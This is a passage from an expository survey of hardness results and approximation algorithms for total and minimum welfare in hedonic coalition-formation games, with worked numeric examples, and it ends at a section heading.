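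The problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it remains hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. In the translation from correlation clustering, for example, every value is 1 or −1. A problem that is only weakly NP-hard may have an algorithm that is fast when the numbers are not very large.

### Turning machines and jobs into agents

To prove that maximizing the minimum is also strongly NP-hard, Aziz and colleagues start from a scheduling problem. The aim is to divide a set of jobs among several identical machines so that the machine with the least work has as much as possible.

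Suppose there are two machines and five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. A natural method is to go through the jobs from longest to shortest and give each to the machine with less work so far. The two 3-hour jobs then go to different machines, each machine gets a 2-hour job, and one of them also gets the last job. The loads are 7 and 5 hours. A better schedule gives both 3-hour jobs to one machine and all the 2-hour jobs to the other, so each machine has 6 hours. No schedule can give both machines more than 6 hours, because the jobs take 12 hours in total.

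In the corresponding game, each machine and each job is an agent, so there are seven agents. They have the following values:

| | Value of a machine | Value of a job |
|---|---|---|
| To a machine | −13 | length of the job |
| To a job | 12 | 0 |

The 12 is the total length of the jobs, and the −13 outweighs it. If both machines are in the same coalition, each gets at most 12 − 13 = −1. A job without a machine gets 0. Since some partitions give everyone a positive utility, the best partition must put the machines in separate coalitions and every job with one of them. Each job then gets 12. A machine gets the total length of its jobs, which is at most 12, so the lowest utility is the smaller of the two machines' totals. The natural method corresponds to a partition with a minimum of 5, and the best partition has a minimum of 6.

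The same translation works for any number of machines and jobs, with the total length in place of 12. A fast algorithm for maximizing minimum welfare would therefore also solve the scheduling problem. Even one that only handled games in which agents' values are small whole numbers would do so, because the scheduling problem is strongly NP-hard. Finding a leximin-best partition is at least as hard as maximizing minimum welfare, since such a partition also has the highest minimum.

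In this game, a job values its machine at 12, but the machine values the job at only 2 or 3. This asymmetry left open whether the minimum might be easier to maximize when agents value each other equally. Hanaka, Kiya and colleagues (2019) prove in *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* that the problem remains strongly NP-hard.

### Checking a partition is hard too

According to Elkind and colleagues, *Computing desirable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2013) proves that checking whether a given partition maximizes the worst-off agent's utility is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check evidence that the answer is "no". A coNP-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, and a fast algorithm for it would imply that P = NP.

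In the scheduling example, presenting the partition with a minimum of 6 is enough to refute the claim that 5 is the highest possible minimum. Confirming that 6 is the highest requires showing that no other partition does better. Here the total length proves it, because two machines cannot both have more than half of 12 hours. The total is not always enough, though. Three jobs of 4 hours also take 12 hours, but one of the two machines gets at most one job, so the highest minimum is 4. Unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some games have no short proof that the best partition is the best.

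### Two goals that are easy

A designer who only wants to make one agent as happy as possible has a much easier task. For each agent, the designer adds up the values it gives to those it likes. The designer then puts the agent with the highest sum in a coalition with everyone it likes, and the rest in another coalition.

The result can be very bad for the others. Among the four agents in the line, B values A at 1 and C at 10, so putting A, B and C together gives B its sum of 11. But A and C are incompatible, so A gets −19 and C gets −10.

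It can also be easy to find a Pareto optimal partition, meaning one where no alternative makes some agent better off without making another worse off. If no value is 0, Aziz and colleagues find one using serial dictatorship. One agent, the first dictator, forms a coalition with everyone it likes. Then one of the remaining agents does the same with those still available, and this repeats until everyone has a coalition. Each dictator gets its unique best coalition among the agents left at its turn, so in any other partition, the first dictator whose coalition differs is worse off.

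The outcome depends heavily on who goes first. If A is the first dictator in the four-agent line, it takes B, and C and D then form a pair, which is also the partition with the highest minimum. If B goes first, it takes A and C, giving the partition where A gets −19. Both partitions are Pareto optimal, so we can infer little from Pareto optimality alone about how the worst-off agent fares.

Bullinger (2020), in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, extends the method to all symmetric additive games, including those in which some agents are indifferent to each other. After the dictator chooses, the members of its coalition may add agents they like, provided that everyone who has already chosen is indifferent to those agents. Bullinger also proves that it is NP-hard to find a Pareto optimal partition in which nobody would rather be alone, even in symmetric games where no value exceeds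 3. Such a partition always exists, because one can start with everyone alone and keep making changes that help someone and hurt nobody until no such change remains. But finding the next change can be NP-hard.

Serial dictatorship finds a Pareto optimal partition quickly, but Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even if values are symmetric and none is 0. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether some triples in a collection cover every element exactly once. Suppose there are six elements. In the initial partition, the six corresponding agents are together and value each other at 1/5, so each gets 1. Each triple has three further agents, w, x and y. Agents x and y start together and value each other at 3, and w starts alone.

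If y leaves x to join the three elements of its triple, it still gets 3, because it values each of them at 1. Its former partner x can pair with w, whom it also values at 3, and w's utility rises from 0 to 3. The three elements also gain, since each gets 1 from y and 2/5 from the other two. But the three elements left behind now get only 2/5 each. To avoid hurting them, another y must join exactly those three. The initial partition can therefore be improved without hurting anyone only if some of the triples cover every element exactly once. With many elements, an improvement may require many agents to move at once, so checking small changes does not settle whether one exists.

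### Partitioning a network into triangles

Aziz and colleagues prove in *Welfare Maximization in Fractional Hedonic Games* that finding the best partition in fractional games is hard even if all values are 0 or 1 and any two agents value each other equally. They reduce from partition into triangles, the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a network can be divided into groups of three whose members are all linked to each other. The problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) even if every node has one of three colors and only nodes of different colors are linked.

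The nodes become agents, and linked agents value each other at 1. In a coalition of three mutual friends, each agent gets 2/3. The proof shows that no coalition can have a higher average. If a coalition contains x, y and z agents of the three colors, at most xy + yz + xz pairs are friends, so the average utility is at most

2(xy + yz + xz) / (x + y + z)².

This is at most 2/3, because x² + y² + z² is at least xy + yz + xz. A pair has an average of 1/2, and a coalition with two agents of one color and one of each of the other two has at most 5/8. An average of 2/3 is possible only if the three colors are equally common and all agents of different colors are friends. Such a coalition can be split into triangles. Without the colors, this argument would fail, because four mutual friends get 3/4 each.

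With n agents, total welfare can therefore reach 2n/3 only if the network can be partitioned into triangles. The same condition must hold for the worst-off agent to get 2/3, since the average would then be at least 2/3. It must also hold for Nash welfare to reach 2/3, because a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average. A fast algorithm for maximizing any of these three measures would solve the triangle problem.

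Hanaka, Ikeyama and Ono (2023), in *Maximizing Utilitarian and Egalitarian Welfare of Fractional Hedonic Games on Tree-like Graphs*, report that earlier work proved that maximizing total welfare is NP-hard even if every agent has exactly three friends. The problem becomes easy when each agent is friends with all but at most two of the others.

### Four copies of each node

The simple translation from triangles does not work under friends appreciation, because one more friend outweighs any number of enemies. If a triangle's members have friends elsewhere, they would rather be in a larger coalition with those friends. Elkind and colleagues solve this by replacing each node v of the original network with four agents, a, b, c and z. Agent z is friends with the other three and nobody else. If two nodes are linked, their a agents are friends, as are their b agents and their c agents.

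If three nodes form a triangle, their 12 agents can form a coalition. Each z is with its three friends. Each a is with its own z and the two other a agents, so it also has three friends, and the same is true of each b and c. Every agent therefore has three friends and eight enemies in the coalition, which gives it a utility of 3 − 8/n, where n is the total number of agents.

No partition can have a minimum above 3 − 8/n, and this value is only possible if the original network can be partitioned into triangles. Since 3 − 8/n is more than 2, every agent needs at least three friends in its coalition. Each z must therefore be with its own a, b and c, so every coalition consists of complete sets of four. A coalition with more than three sets would give each z more than eight enemies. Each a also needs two other a agents as friends, so each coalition must have exactly three sets, and their three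 original nodes must all be linked. Because each z has only three friends, no partition can give every agent more than three, so the best partition depends on the number of enemies.

Friendship is mutual in this game, so maximizing the worst-off agent's utility under friends appreciation is NP-hard even for symmetric games. It is also NP-hard under enemies aversion, where the smallest group of mutual friends must be as large as possible.

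### Networks shaped like trees

Some of these proofs use games in which every pair of agents has a nonzero value, but in many real social networks, people have no opinion of most others. Hanaka and colleagues therefore study sparse networks, in which two agents are linked only if at least one gives the other a nonzero value.

The easiest case is a symmetric additive game whose network is a tree, which has no cycles. Removing all negative links splits the tree into pieces, and each piece becomes a coalition. Everyone is then with all the agents they like and none they dislike. Two agents who dislike each other cannot end up together, because the link between them was the only path from one to the other. This partition maximizes both total and minimum welfare. The four agents in the line do not form a tree in this sense, because the incompatible pairs are also linked.

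Finding the highest minimum on a tree takes slightly more work when values are not symmetric. The algorithm picks a target and checks whether every agent can reach it. It starts with a leaf, an agent with only one link. If the leaf cannot reach the target with or without its neighbor, the target is unreachable. If the leaf needs its neighbor, the algorithm merges the two and records what the neighbor gains or loses. If the leaf has to be alone, the algorithm removes it. If the leaf can reach the target either way, it joins its neighbor only if this helps the neighbor. Each step leaves a smaller tree, so the check is fast, and repeating it with different targets finds the highest minimum.

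For example, suppose X and Z are each linked only to Y. X values Y at 2, Y values X at −1, Y values Z at 3, and Z values Y at 1. To reach a target of 1, X must join Y, which leaves Y at −1. Z must also join Y, which raises Y to 2. All three therefore reach the target together. A target of 2 is impossible because Z can never get more than 1.

### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. One covers the network with overlapping groups of agents, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every two linked agents must share a bag, and the bags containing any given agent must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest possible width. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, because each bag can be a linked pair. A cycle has treewidth 2, and n agents who are all linked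 to each other have treewidth n − 1.

Low treewidth helps because the network can be processed in pieces connected through only a few agents. Suppose five agents form a cycle with symmetric additive values: A and B value each other at 3, B and C at −5, C and D at 4, D and E at 2, and E and A at 1. The bags {A,B,C}, {A,C,D} and {A,D,E}, in this order, form a tree decomposition of width 2. The following method counts the value of each link within a coalition once, so the total welfare is twice the result.

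B is linked only to A and C. If A and C are together, B should stay alone, which adds 0, because joining them would add 3 − 5 = −2. If A and C are apart, B should join A, which adds 3. The algorithm records these two results, drops B, and moves on to C. If A and D are together, C should join them, for a sum of 0 + 4 = 4. If they are apart, C should join D, for a sum of 3 + 4 = 7. Finally, E adds 3 if A and D are together, or 2 by joining D if they are apart. This brings the sums to 7 and 9, so the best partition is {A,B}, {C,D,E}, with a total welfare of 18.

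This technique, called dynamic programming, records only the best result in the part of the network already processed for each way of grouping the agents in a bag. The number of groupings depends on the size of the bag, not the size of the network. For any fixed treewidth, the time needed to maximize total welfare in additive games therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### Why the minimum needs more memory

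The same method has to record more when it maximizes the utility of the worst-off agent. It must track how much utility each agent in the current bag has so far, because the agent may have more partners in a part of the network not yet processed. If values are large, the number of possible amounts can be enormous.

Hanaka and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable unless P = NP. In additive games, maximizing the minimum is weakly NP-hard even if the treewidth is only 2 and values are symmetric. Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two sets with equal sums. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 sum to 12, so each set must sum to 6. In the corresponding game, two agents called hubs strongly dislike each other, and each number has an agent whom both hubs value at that number. Each of these agents also has two companions, with values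 chosen so that all three get exactly 6 if they stay together and join a hub, and at least one gets less otherwise. Everyone can get 6 only if the agents who join each hub have numbers that sum to 6.

The treewidth is 2 because each number's agent can be in one bag with the two hubs and another with its companions. An agent adds the same amount to the total whichever hub it joins, but the minimum depends on how the amounts are divided between the hubs, so the algorithm has to keep track of each hub's sum. With these five numbers, a hub's sum is between 0 and 12, but if the numbers have hundreds of digits, a table of possible sums can become too large to store.

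If all values are small whole numbers, dynamic programming maximizes minimum welfare quickly for any fixed treewidth. Hanaka and colleagues also cite Peters, who showed that both total and minimum welfare are easy to maximize if the treewidth and the number of links per agent are small. The limit on links excludes networks with hubs linked to everyone.

In fractional games, the algorithm must also track the size of each unfinished coalition to know what to divide by. Hanaka and colleagues show that this is manageable when the games are symmetric. If values are 0 or 1, both measures are easy to maximize for any fixed treewidth. The researchers leave open whether the total is still easy to maximize when values can be very large.

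They do find a sharp difference between the two measures in networks with a small vertex cover, a set of agents that includes at least one member of every linked pair. Suppose four experts form a vertex cover, so everyone else is linked only to experts. To maximize the total, the algorithm can try every way of placing the experts in coalitions of given sizes. Once these are fixed, each other agent adds a known amount to the total for each coalition it might join, whatever the other non-experts do. At most five coalitions are needed, because those without an expert have a total of 0 and can be merged. Maximizing the minimum is NP-hard even with four experts, because the numbers problem can again be encoded in what two of them receive.

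| Game | Network | Highest total | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Tree | Fast | Fast |
| Additive | Treewidth 2 | Fast | NP-hard if values can be very large |
| Additive | Vertex cover of 4 | Fast | NP-hard if values can be very large |
| Symmetric fractional, values 0 or 1 | Any fixed treewidth | Fast | Fast |
| Symmetric fractional | Vertex cover of 4 | Fast | NP-hard if values can be very large |

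The total is also easy to maximize in some networks with high treewidth. In a block graph, groups of mutual friends overlap in at most one agent and do not form larger cycles. The four mutual friends and the outsider who is friends with one of them form a block graph. For fractional games with values of 0 or 1, Hanaka and colleagues prove that some partition with the highest total consists only of groups of mutual friends and stars, in which one agent is friends with all the others, who are not friends with each other. Their algorithm considers only these coalitions, so it is fast even when the groups of friends are large.

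Treewidth helps little with friends appreciation and enemies aversion as defined here. Each agent regards every other agent as either a friend or an enemy, so every pair has a nonzero value and the treewidth is n − 1. The easy cases of these games depend only on the network of friendships.

### Preferences that leave few choices

Under enemies aversion, the minimum utility is easy to maximize if no three agents are all mutual friends, because any coalition of three or more then includes enemies. Everyone can have a positive utility only if the agents can be divided into pairs of mutual friends, which a fast matching algorithm can check. The highest minimum is 1 if this is possible and 0 otherwise, in which case it is optimal to put each agent in a coalition of its own. For example, four agents with friendships only between neighbors in a line can form two pairs. If one agent is friends with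 the three others and they are not friends with each other, only one pair can form.

Under friends appreciation, the minimum utility is easy to maximize if each agent has exactly one friend. Nobody has a positive utility without that friend, so an algorithm can link every agent to its friend and make each connected group a coalition. Splitting a group would separate someone from their only friend, and merging two groups would only add enemies. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are each other's friends and 3's friend is 1, while 4 and 5 are each other's friends and 6's friend is 5. The best partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, in which everyone has one friend and one enemy and gets 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

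The problem can also be simpler in anonymous games, where agents care only about how many partners they have, not who they are. In the hiking problem posed by Gerhard Woeginger, each hiker accepts a range of group sizes, and the task is to decide whether everyone can be in a group of acceptable size. *Solving Woeginger's Hiking Problem* (2023) gives a fast dynamic programming algorithm, which works because whenever a solution exists, there is one with a simple structure.

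The algorithm can also maximize the minimum utility if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent has an ideal group size and likes a group less the further its size is from the ideal in either direction. The sizes that give an agent at least a given target utility then form an unbroken range, so checking whether everyone can reach the target is a hiking problem. Trying different targets finds the highest minimum. The same approach works if preferences are single-peaked in some other order of sizes shared by all agents, but *Solving Woeginger's Hiking Problem* leaves open whether total utility is easy to maximize in that case.

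## How close can a fast algorithm come to the highest total?

Because finding the partition with the highest total welfare is NP-hard, a designer may settle for a fast algorithm that provably comes close. In additively separable games with negative values, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total much higher than that of the best division into pairs, which may be only about 1 per cent of the highest total when there are 100 agents. Much better guarantees are possible if positive values outweigh negative ones, if compatibility is random, or if enemies count for little. They are also possible in fractional games, because averaging limits what an agent can gain from a large coalition.

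### A hub and a hidden clique

Bullinger and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε > 0, no fast algorithm for total welfare has an approximation ratio of n^(1−ε) unless P = NP. The result holds even for symmetric games in which every value is 1, 0 or −v, for any fixed v ≥ 1.

The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, the largest set of nodes that are all linked to each other. David Zuckerman showed in 2006 that no fast algorithm can always find a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest, again unless P = NP.

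Bullinger and colleagues turn a network into a game by making each node an agent and adding one more agent, the hub. The hub and every other agent value each other at 1. Any two agents other than the hub value each other at 0 if their nodes are linked and at −v if not.

Suppose v is 1, nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and node 4 is linked only to node 3. If all four agents join the hub, their values with the hub add 4, and the unlinked pairs {1,4} and {2,4} subtract 2. Each value counts for both agents in the pair, so the total is 2(4 − 2) = 4. If agent 4 leaves, the total rises to 6.

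The same step works in any network. When an agent leaves a coalition that includes the hub and someone the agent is not linked to, the coalition loses a value of 1 and at least one value of −v, so the total does not fall. Repeating this leaves the hub with a clique of some size k and a total of 2k. Breaking up the coalitions without the hub cannot lower the total either, since they contain no positive values.

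Any partition with a total of W can therefore be turned quickly into a clique of at least W/2 nodes. The highest possible total is twice the size of the largest clique, so an algorithm that came within some factor of the highest total would also give a clique within that factor of the largest. In the best partition, everyone outside the hub's coalition gets nothing.

*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games* (Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio, 2020) had already proved the same limit for enemies aversion. Suppose all friendships are mutual, the largest clique of friends has K members, and the largest coalition in an algorithm's partition is a clique of k members. The highest total is at least K(K − 1), while the algorithm's total is at most n(k − 1), because nobody has more than k − 1 friends in their coalition. If the algorithm guaranteed a ratio of n^(1−ε), K would be at most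 n^(1−ε/2) times k, and Zuckerman's theorem rules out such an algorithm too.

The problem is just as hard in the hub game, where the only negative value is −1, as in these games, where an enemy counts as −n. The difficulty therefore does not depend on dislikes that grow with the number of agents.

If friendships are mutual, finding large cliques is the main obstacle under enemies aversion. *On the approximability of maximum and minimum edge clique partition problems* (Dessmark, Jansson and colleagues, 2007) studies the equivalent problem of dividing a network into cliques that keep as many links as possible, which arises in classifying DNA clones. A simple method makes the largest clique a coalition, removes its members, and repeats. If this clique has k members, it adds k(k − 1) to the total. In the best partition, each of these agents has at most k − 1 friends in its coalition, so removing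 all k lowers that partition's total by at most 2k(k − 1). Each step therefore adds at least half of what it removes from the best partition, so the method reaches at least half the highest total, a ratio of 2. The method is fast for networks whose largest cliques are easy to find.

When some friendships are one-sided, the best partition may contain a few pairs in which only one agent regards the other as a friend. Flammini and Varricchio (2022), in *Strategyproof mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games*, report a ratio of 1 + √2, or about 2.4, for an algorithm that may take exponential time.

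### What pairing achieves

A fast algorithm can find a maximum-weight matching, which is the best division of the agents into pairs and single agents. Bullinger and Romen (2023) explain in *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution* why this matching guarantees a ratio of about n in every additively separable game.

The argument can be explained with a round-robin tournament. If n is even, n players can all meet each other exactly once in n − 1 rounds, with everyone playing in each round. The rounds divide all possible pairs of agents into n − 1 matchings, so at least one matching contains 1/(n − 1) or more of the total positive value. Splitting up its negative pairs gives a partition with at least that value, and the best matching is at least as good. No partition can have more than the total positive value, so the highest total is at most n − 1 times the best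 matching's total. For odd n, adding a dummy agent worth 0 to everyone gives a ratio of at most n. If two agents value each other differently, the algorithm can replace both values with their average, which leaves the total unchanged.

The bound is tight for matchings. If 100 agents all value each other at 1, the grand coalition has a total of 9,900, while 50 pairs have a total of 100. Running several fast algorithms and keeping the best result could help in this game, where the best partition is obvious, but the hardness theorem implies that no such combination can have a much better ratio on every game.

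With ε = 0.1, for example, the theorem rules out a ratio of n^0.9. For 100 agents this is about 63, which would guarantee only 1.6 per cent of the highest total, compared with 1 per cent for matching, whose ratio is 99. With ε = 0.01, the ratio ruled out is about 95. These figures only illustrate how little room there is to improve on matching, since the theorem concerns large n.

An even simpler algorithm goes through the agents in a fixed order and pairs each with the first available mutual friend. It finds at least half as many pairs as the largest matching, because each pair it forms can block at most two pairs of that matching. Flammini and colleagues prove that its ratio under enemies aversion is at most (1 + √2)n.

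### When the values sum to at least zero

Total welfare is easier to approximate when the values in the game sum to zero or more. For this case, Bullinger and colleagues give a fast randomized algorithm with an approximation ratio of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times the logarithm of the number of agents, n. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 only doubles log n, but it multiplies the ratio guaranteed by a matching by about 100.

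The algorithm builds on correlation clustering, which has the same optimal partitions. But a partition that is near-optimal for correlation clustering may be far from optimal for total welfare, because correlation clustering also gives credit for keeping incompatible agents apart. Suppose every pair is labeled "similar" or "different". Putting everyone together satisfies all the "similar" labels, and leaving everyone alone satisfies all the "different" ones, so whichever of the two is better satisfies at least half of the labels. This guarantees a ratio of 2 for correlation clustering, but leaving everyone alone gives a total welfare of 0.

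In the version with weights, a partition's score is its total welfare minus V/2, where V is the sum of all values in the game. Suppose X and Y value each other at 1, X and Z at −9, and Y and Z at 0, so V is −16. The best partition puts X and Y together, with a total welfare of 2 and a score of 10. Leaving everyone alone has a score of 8, which is 80 per cent of the best score, even though its total welfare is 0.

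This cannot happen if V is at least 0, because total welfare is then the score plus a nonnegative amount. A partition whose score is at least a tenth of the best score therefore also has at least a tenth of the highest total welfare.

Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth published a randomized algorithm in 2004 that divides the agents into two coalitions and comes within a factor of O(log n) of the best score for two. Bullinger and colleagues show that allowing only two coalitions loses at most another factor of 2. If a coin flip assigns each coalition in the best partition to one of two new coalitions, agents who were together stay together, and two agents who were apart end up together half of the time. If W is the original total and A is the sum of the values between different coalitions, the new total is W + A/2 on average. The sum of all values, V = W + A, is at least 0, so A is at least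 −W and the average is at least W/2.

The condition is more demanding when dislikes are stronger. If friends are worth 1 and enemies −1, at least half of the relationships must be friendly. Under enemies aversion, with 100 agents and mutual friendships, at most 49 of the 4,950 pairs can be enemies.

*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) applies correlation clustering to federated learning, in which several participants train a model together without pooling their data. Its guarantee does not require a nonnegative total, because it subtracts an amount that depends on the sum of the negative values. This deduction can reduce the guarantee to zero. Suppose the best partition keeps together pairs worth 10 in total and no negative pairs, and the negative values in the game add up to −10. The score also includes 10 for keeping the negative pairs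 apart, so the best score is 20. An algorithm that achieves half of this may get all 10 from separating agents and nothing from putting them together.

### Values of −1 and 1

The hardness of games with values of only −1 and 1 depends on whether they are symmetric. If asymmetric values are allowed, we can adapt the hub game by having one agent in each linked pair value its partner at 1 and the partner value it at −1. These values sum to zero, so every partition has the same total as before, and the limit of n^(1−ε) still applies.

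This does not work in a symmetric game, where linked agents must value each other at 1 instead of 0. A coalition can then have a high total even if it is far from a clique. If 60 per cent of the pairs among 100 agents are friends and 40 per cent are enemies, the grand coalition has a total of 1,980, although the largest clique may be small. A partition with a high total therefore may not reveal a large clique.

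Bullinger and colleagues ask whether a fast algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for these symmetric games, which still appears to be an open question. The O(log n) guarantee applies if at least half of the pairs are friends. If most pairs are enemies, there is a wide gap between the ratio guaranteed by a matching, which grows in proportion to n, and the known hardness result, which is about finding the exact optimum.

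### Random compatibility and teams with roles

In the worst case, a game can contain one large clique that a fast algorithm will not find. If compatibility is random, the largest clique is probably not much larger than the ones that are easy to find. Bullinger and colleagues use this to obtain better guarantees for enemies aversion in two random models.

In the simpler model, every pair of agents is compatible with the same probability, independently of all other pairs. A greedy algorithm starts a coalition with one agent and keeps adding agents who are compatible with all current members. When no one else fits, it starts another coalition. It stops once a completed coalition is smaller than a set threshold, and puts each remaining agent in a coalition of its own.

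If half of all pairs are compatible, the threshold is half the base-2 logarithm of n, or about 5 for 1,000 agents. For large n, the algorithm very probably places almost everyone in a coalition of at least this size. The largest clique also grows in proportion to log n, so the ratio is constant. It is about 16 in this case, according to a rough calculation in the paper.

The second model is the company where a team should have at most one person in each role. It has k roles with equally many people in each, and two people with different roles are incompatible with probability p. The number of roles, k, must be small compared with n / log n.

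If p is at most some constant times 1/k, the greedy algorithm very probably forms nearly as many teams as there are people in each role, and each team includes nearly all the roles. Its total is at least about half the maximum, and close to the maximum when there are many roles.

If p stays the same as the number of roles grows, complete teams become practically impossible. With 20 roles and p = 1/4, a team of one random person from each role has 190 pairs, and the probability that all of them are compatible is about 2 in 10²⁴. Bullinger and colleagues therefore divide the roles into sets of about 1/p roles, which in this example means five sets of four, and form teams within each set. Four random people with different roles are all compatible about 18 per cent of the time, so many such teams exist. The total then grows in proportion to n, while the highest possible total grows at most in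 proportion to n log n, so the ratio of the highest possible total to the algorithm's total is O(log n).

The results extend to roles of unequal size if the smallest role has at least a fixed fraction as many people as the largest. The algorithm first reduces every role to the size of the smallest and leaves the surplus people without partners, so they get nothing. This reduces total welfare by at most a constant factor.

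Both models assume that incompatibilities are independent, which is often unrealistic. In a real company, a few difficult people may account for most conflicts, or whole departments may not get along. The guarantees do not cover these patterns, though the greedy algorithm may still work well on them.

### Splitting the agents when friends matter most

Under friends appreciation, an enemy subtracts only 1/n, and a fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the highest total in every game. A natural algorithm puts two agents in the same coalition whenever a chain of friendships connects them, regardless of which agent named the other as a friend. Everyone is then with all their friends, but Flammini and colleagues show that the enemies in a coalition can cancel almost all of the value the friends add.

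Suppose 99 agents each regard agent 1 as their only friend, and agent 1 regards nobody as a friend. The natural algorithm puts all 100 together. The 99 friendships add 1 each and the other 9,801 relationships subtract 0.01 each, so the total is only 0.99. If agent 1 is with 50 of the others and the remaining 49 are each alone, the friendships add 50 and the other relationships subtract 25. The total is then 25, the maximum. Agent 1 gets −1/2 in this partition and would rather be alone.

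Flammini and colleagues solve this by flipping a coin for each agent to split them into two halves, then putting agents in the same coalition if a chain of friendships within their half links them. In the example, agent 1 is with about half of the others on average, the rest are alone, and the total averages 24.75.

The ratio is at most 4 in any such game. The split keeps each friendship within one half with probability 1/2. A connected coalition of k agents contains at least k − 1 friendships, and enemies within it subtract at most k(k − 1)/n from its value. If the coalition has at most n/2 agents, this loss is at most half of what the friendships add. On average, about a quarter of the value of all friendships therefore remains, and no partition's total can exceed the full value. The halves are not always exactly equal, but the proof shows that the average ratio still does not exceed 4.

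In *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences*, Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025) achieve a ratio of 4 + o(1) with a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices. The o(1) term shrinks to 0 as n grows.

### Why pairs do well in fractional games

In an additive game, an agent with 99 friends in its coalition gets 99 times as much as an agent paired with one friend. In a fractional game, the first agent gets 99/100 and the second gets 1/2, so the first gets less than twice as much. This limits the advantage of large coalitions, so matchings achieve constant approximation ratios.

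Aziz and colleagues prove that, in symmetric fractional games with values of 0 or 1, a fast algorithm reaches at least half the highest total, a ratio of 2. The algorithm forms as many pairs of friends as possible. Each agent in a pair gets 1/2, so the total equals the number of pairs.

To see why no partition can have more than twice this total, take any coalition of s agents and pair up as many friends within it as possible. If this gives m pairs and leaves b agents unpaired, then s = 2m + b. No two of the unpaired agents are friends, because they could otherwise form another pair.

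The two members of a pair, U and V, together have at most b + 1 friendships with the agents left over. If U were friends with one of these agents and V with another, each could pair with that friend instead, which would give one more pair. So either only one of the two has friends among the agents left over, with at most b such friendships, or both have the same single friend, which makes two friendships.

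U and V can also each be friends with all 2m − 1 other agents in pairs. Counting each friendship once for each of the two friends, the coalition has a sum of at most

m[2(2m − 1) + 2(b + 1)] = 2m(2m + b) = 2ms.

Dividing by the coalition's size, s, gives a total welfare of at most 2m. Together, the pairs from all coalitions of the best partition form a matching of the whole network. The algorithm's matching has at least as many pairs, so its total is at least half the maximum.

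When 100 agents are all friends with each other, the algorithm forms 50 pairs with a total of 50, while the grand coalition has a total of 99, so the algorithm's ratio cannot be much better than 2. When four agents are all friends with each other and a fifth is friends with only one of them, the algorithm forms two pairs with a total of 2, while the highest possible total is 3.

If the values can differ, a maximum-weight matching has a ratio of at most 4. Within any coalition of the best partition, one can repeatedly pair the two remaining agents who value each other most. Every other link then includes a member of some pair whose link is at least as valuable. The two members of a pair have at most 2(s − 1) links in a coalition of s agents. Each link counts once for each of its two agents, and the sum is divided by s, so the coalition's total is less than four times the combined value of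 the pairs' links. Two agents who value each other at w get w/2 each as a pair, or w together, so these pairs have more than a quarter of the coalition's total. A maximum-weight matching does at least as well as these pairs taken across all coalitions.

The hub game is no longer an obstacle with fractional preferences. A hub with a clique of k agents has a total of 2k/(k + 1), which is less than 2, while the hub with any single agent has a total of 1. Finding the largest clique would therefore improve on that pair's total by less than a factor of 2.

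## How close can a fast algorithm come to the best outcome for the worst-off agent?

An algorithm for total welfare can leave some agents with 0 as long as the others do well enough. But to guarantee any finite ratio for minimum welfare, an algorithm must give every agent a positive utility whenever some partition does, so it must be able to determine whether such a partition exists.

In additively separable games in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether every agent can have a positive utility. Suppose the scheduling game has two machines and jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, and a machine's utility is the total length of its jobs. Suppose each machine also has a companion, an agent who gets a positive utility only by joining that machine, and the machine values its companion at −5.5. Everyone can then have a positive utility only if each machine gets more than 5.5 hours of work, so the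 12 hours of jobs must split into 6 and 6. Deciding whether a list of jobs splits evenly is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm has a finite approximation ratio for minimum welfare in these games unless P = NP.

In 2010, Aziz and colleagues suggested approximation algorithms for both measures as a topic for future research. Fifteen years later, Elkind and colleagues provided the first ones for minimum welfare in friend-and-enemy games. The results differ greatly between enemies aversion and friends appreciation.

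### Enemies aversion and the smallest clique

Under enemies aversion, if any coalition is not a clique of mutual friends, at least one agent would rather be alone. The minimum utility is then negative, which is worse than leaving everyone alone, so one-sided friendships don't affect the best achievable minimum.

In a clique of k agents, each agent gets k − 1, so the worst-off agents are those in the smallest clique. Maximizing minimum welfare means dividing the agents into cliques so that the smallest is as large as possible.

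Elkind and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε > 0, no fast algorithm for this problem achieves an approximation ratio of n^(1−ε) unless P = NP, even if all friendships are mutual. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a network into as few cliques as possible. Zuckerman showed that the minimum number of cliques is as hard to approximate as the size of the largest clique.

Having few cliques makes them large on average, but one may still be tiny. Suppose a network of 12 nodes can be divided into three cliques, with 9, 2 and 1 nodes, but no fewer. If the nodes were the only agents, this partition would leave one agent alone, for a minimum of 0. The reduction therefore adds 12 extra agents who are friends with everyone. Adding four of them to each clique produces coalitions of 13, 6 and 5 agents, which raises the minimum to 4. In general, if m nodes can be divided into k cliques,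 the game with m extra agents has a partition with a minimum of at least m/k − 1.

The translation also works in the other direction. If an algorithm returns a partition with a minimum of 4, each coalition contains at least five of the 24 agents, so there are at most four coalitions. Removing the extra agents leaves at most four cliques that cover the original network. In general, a minimum of s yields at most 2m/(s + 1) cliques. Few cliques therefore imply a high minimum, and vice versa, to within a factor of about 2. On large networks, an algorithm with a ratio of n^(1−ε) would find a division into fewer cliques than Zuckerman's theorem allows.

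### Covering the agents with pairs and triangles

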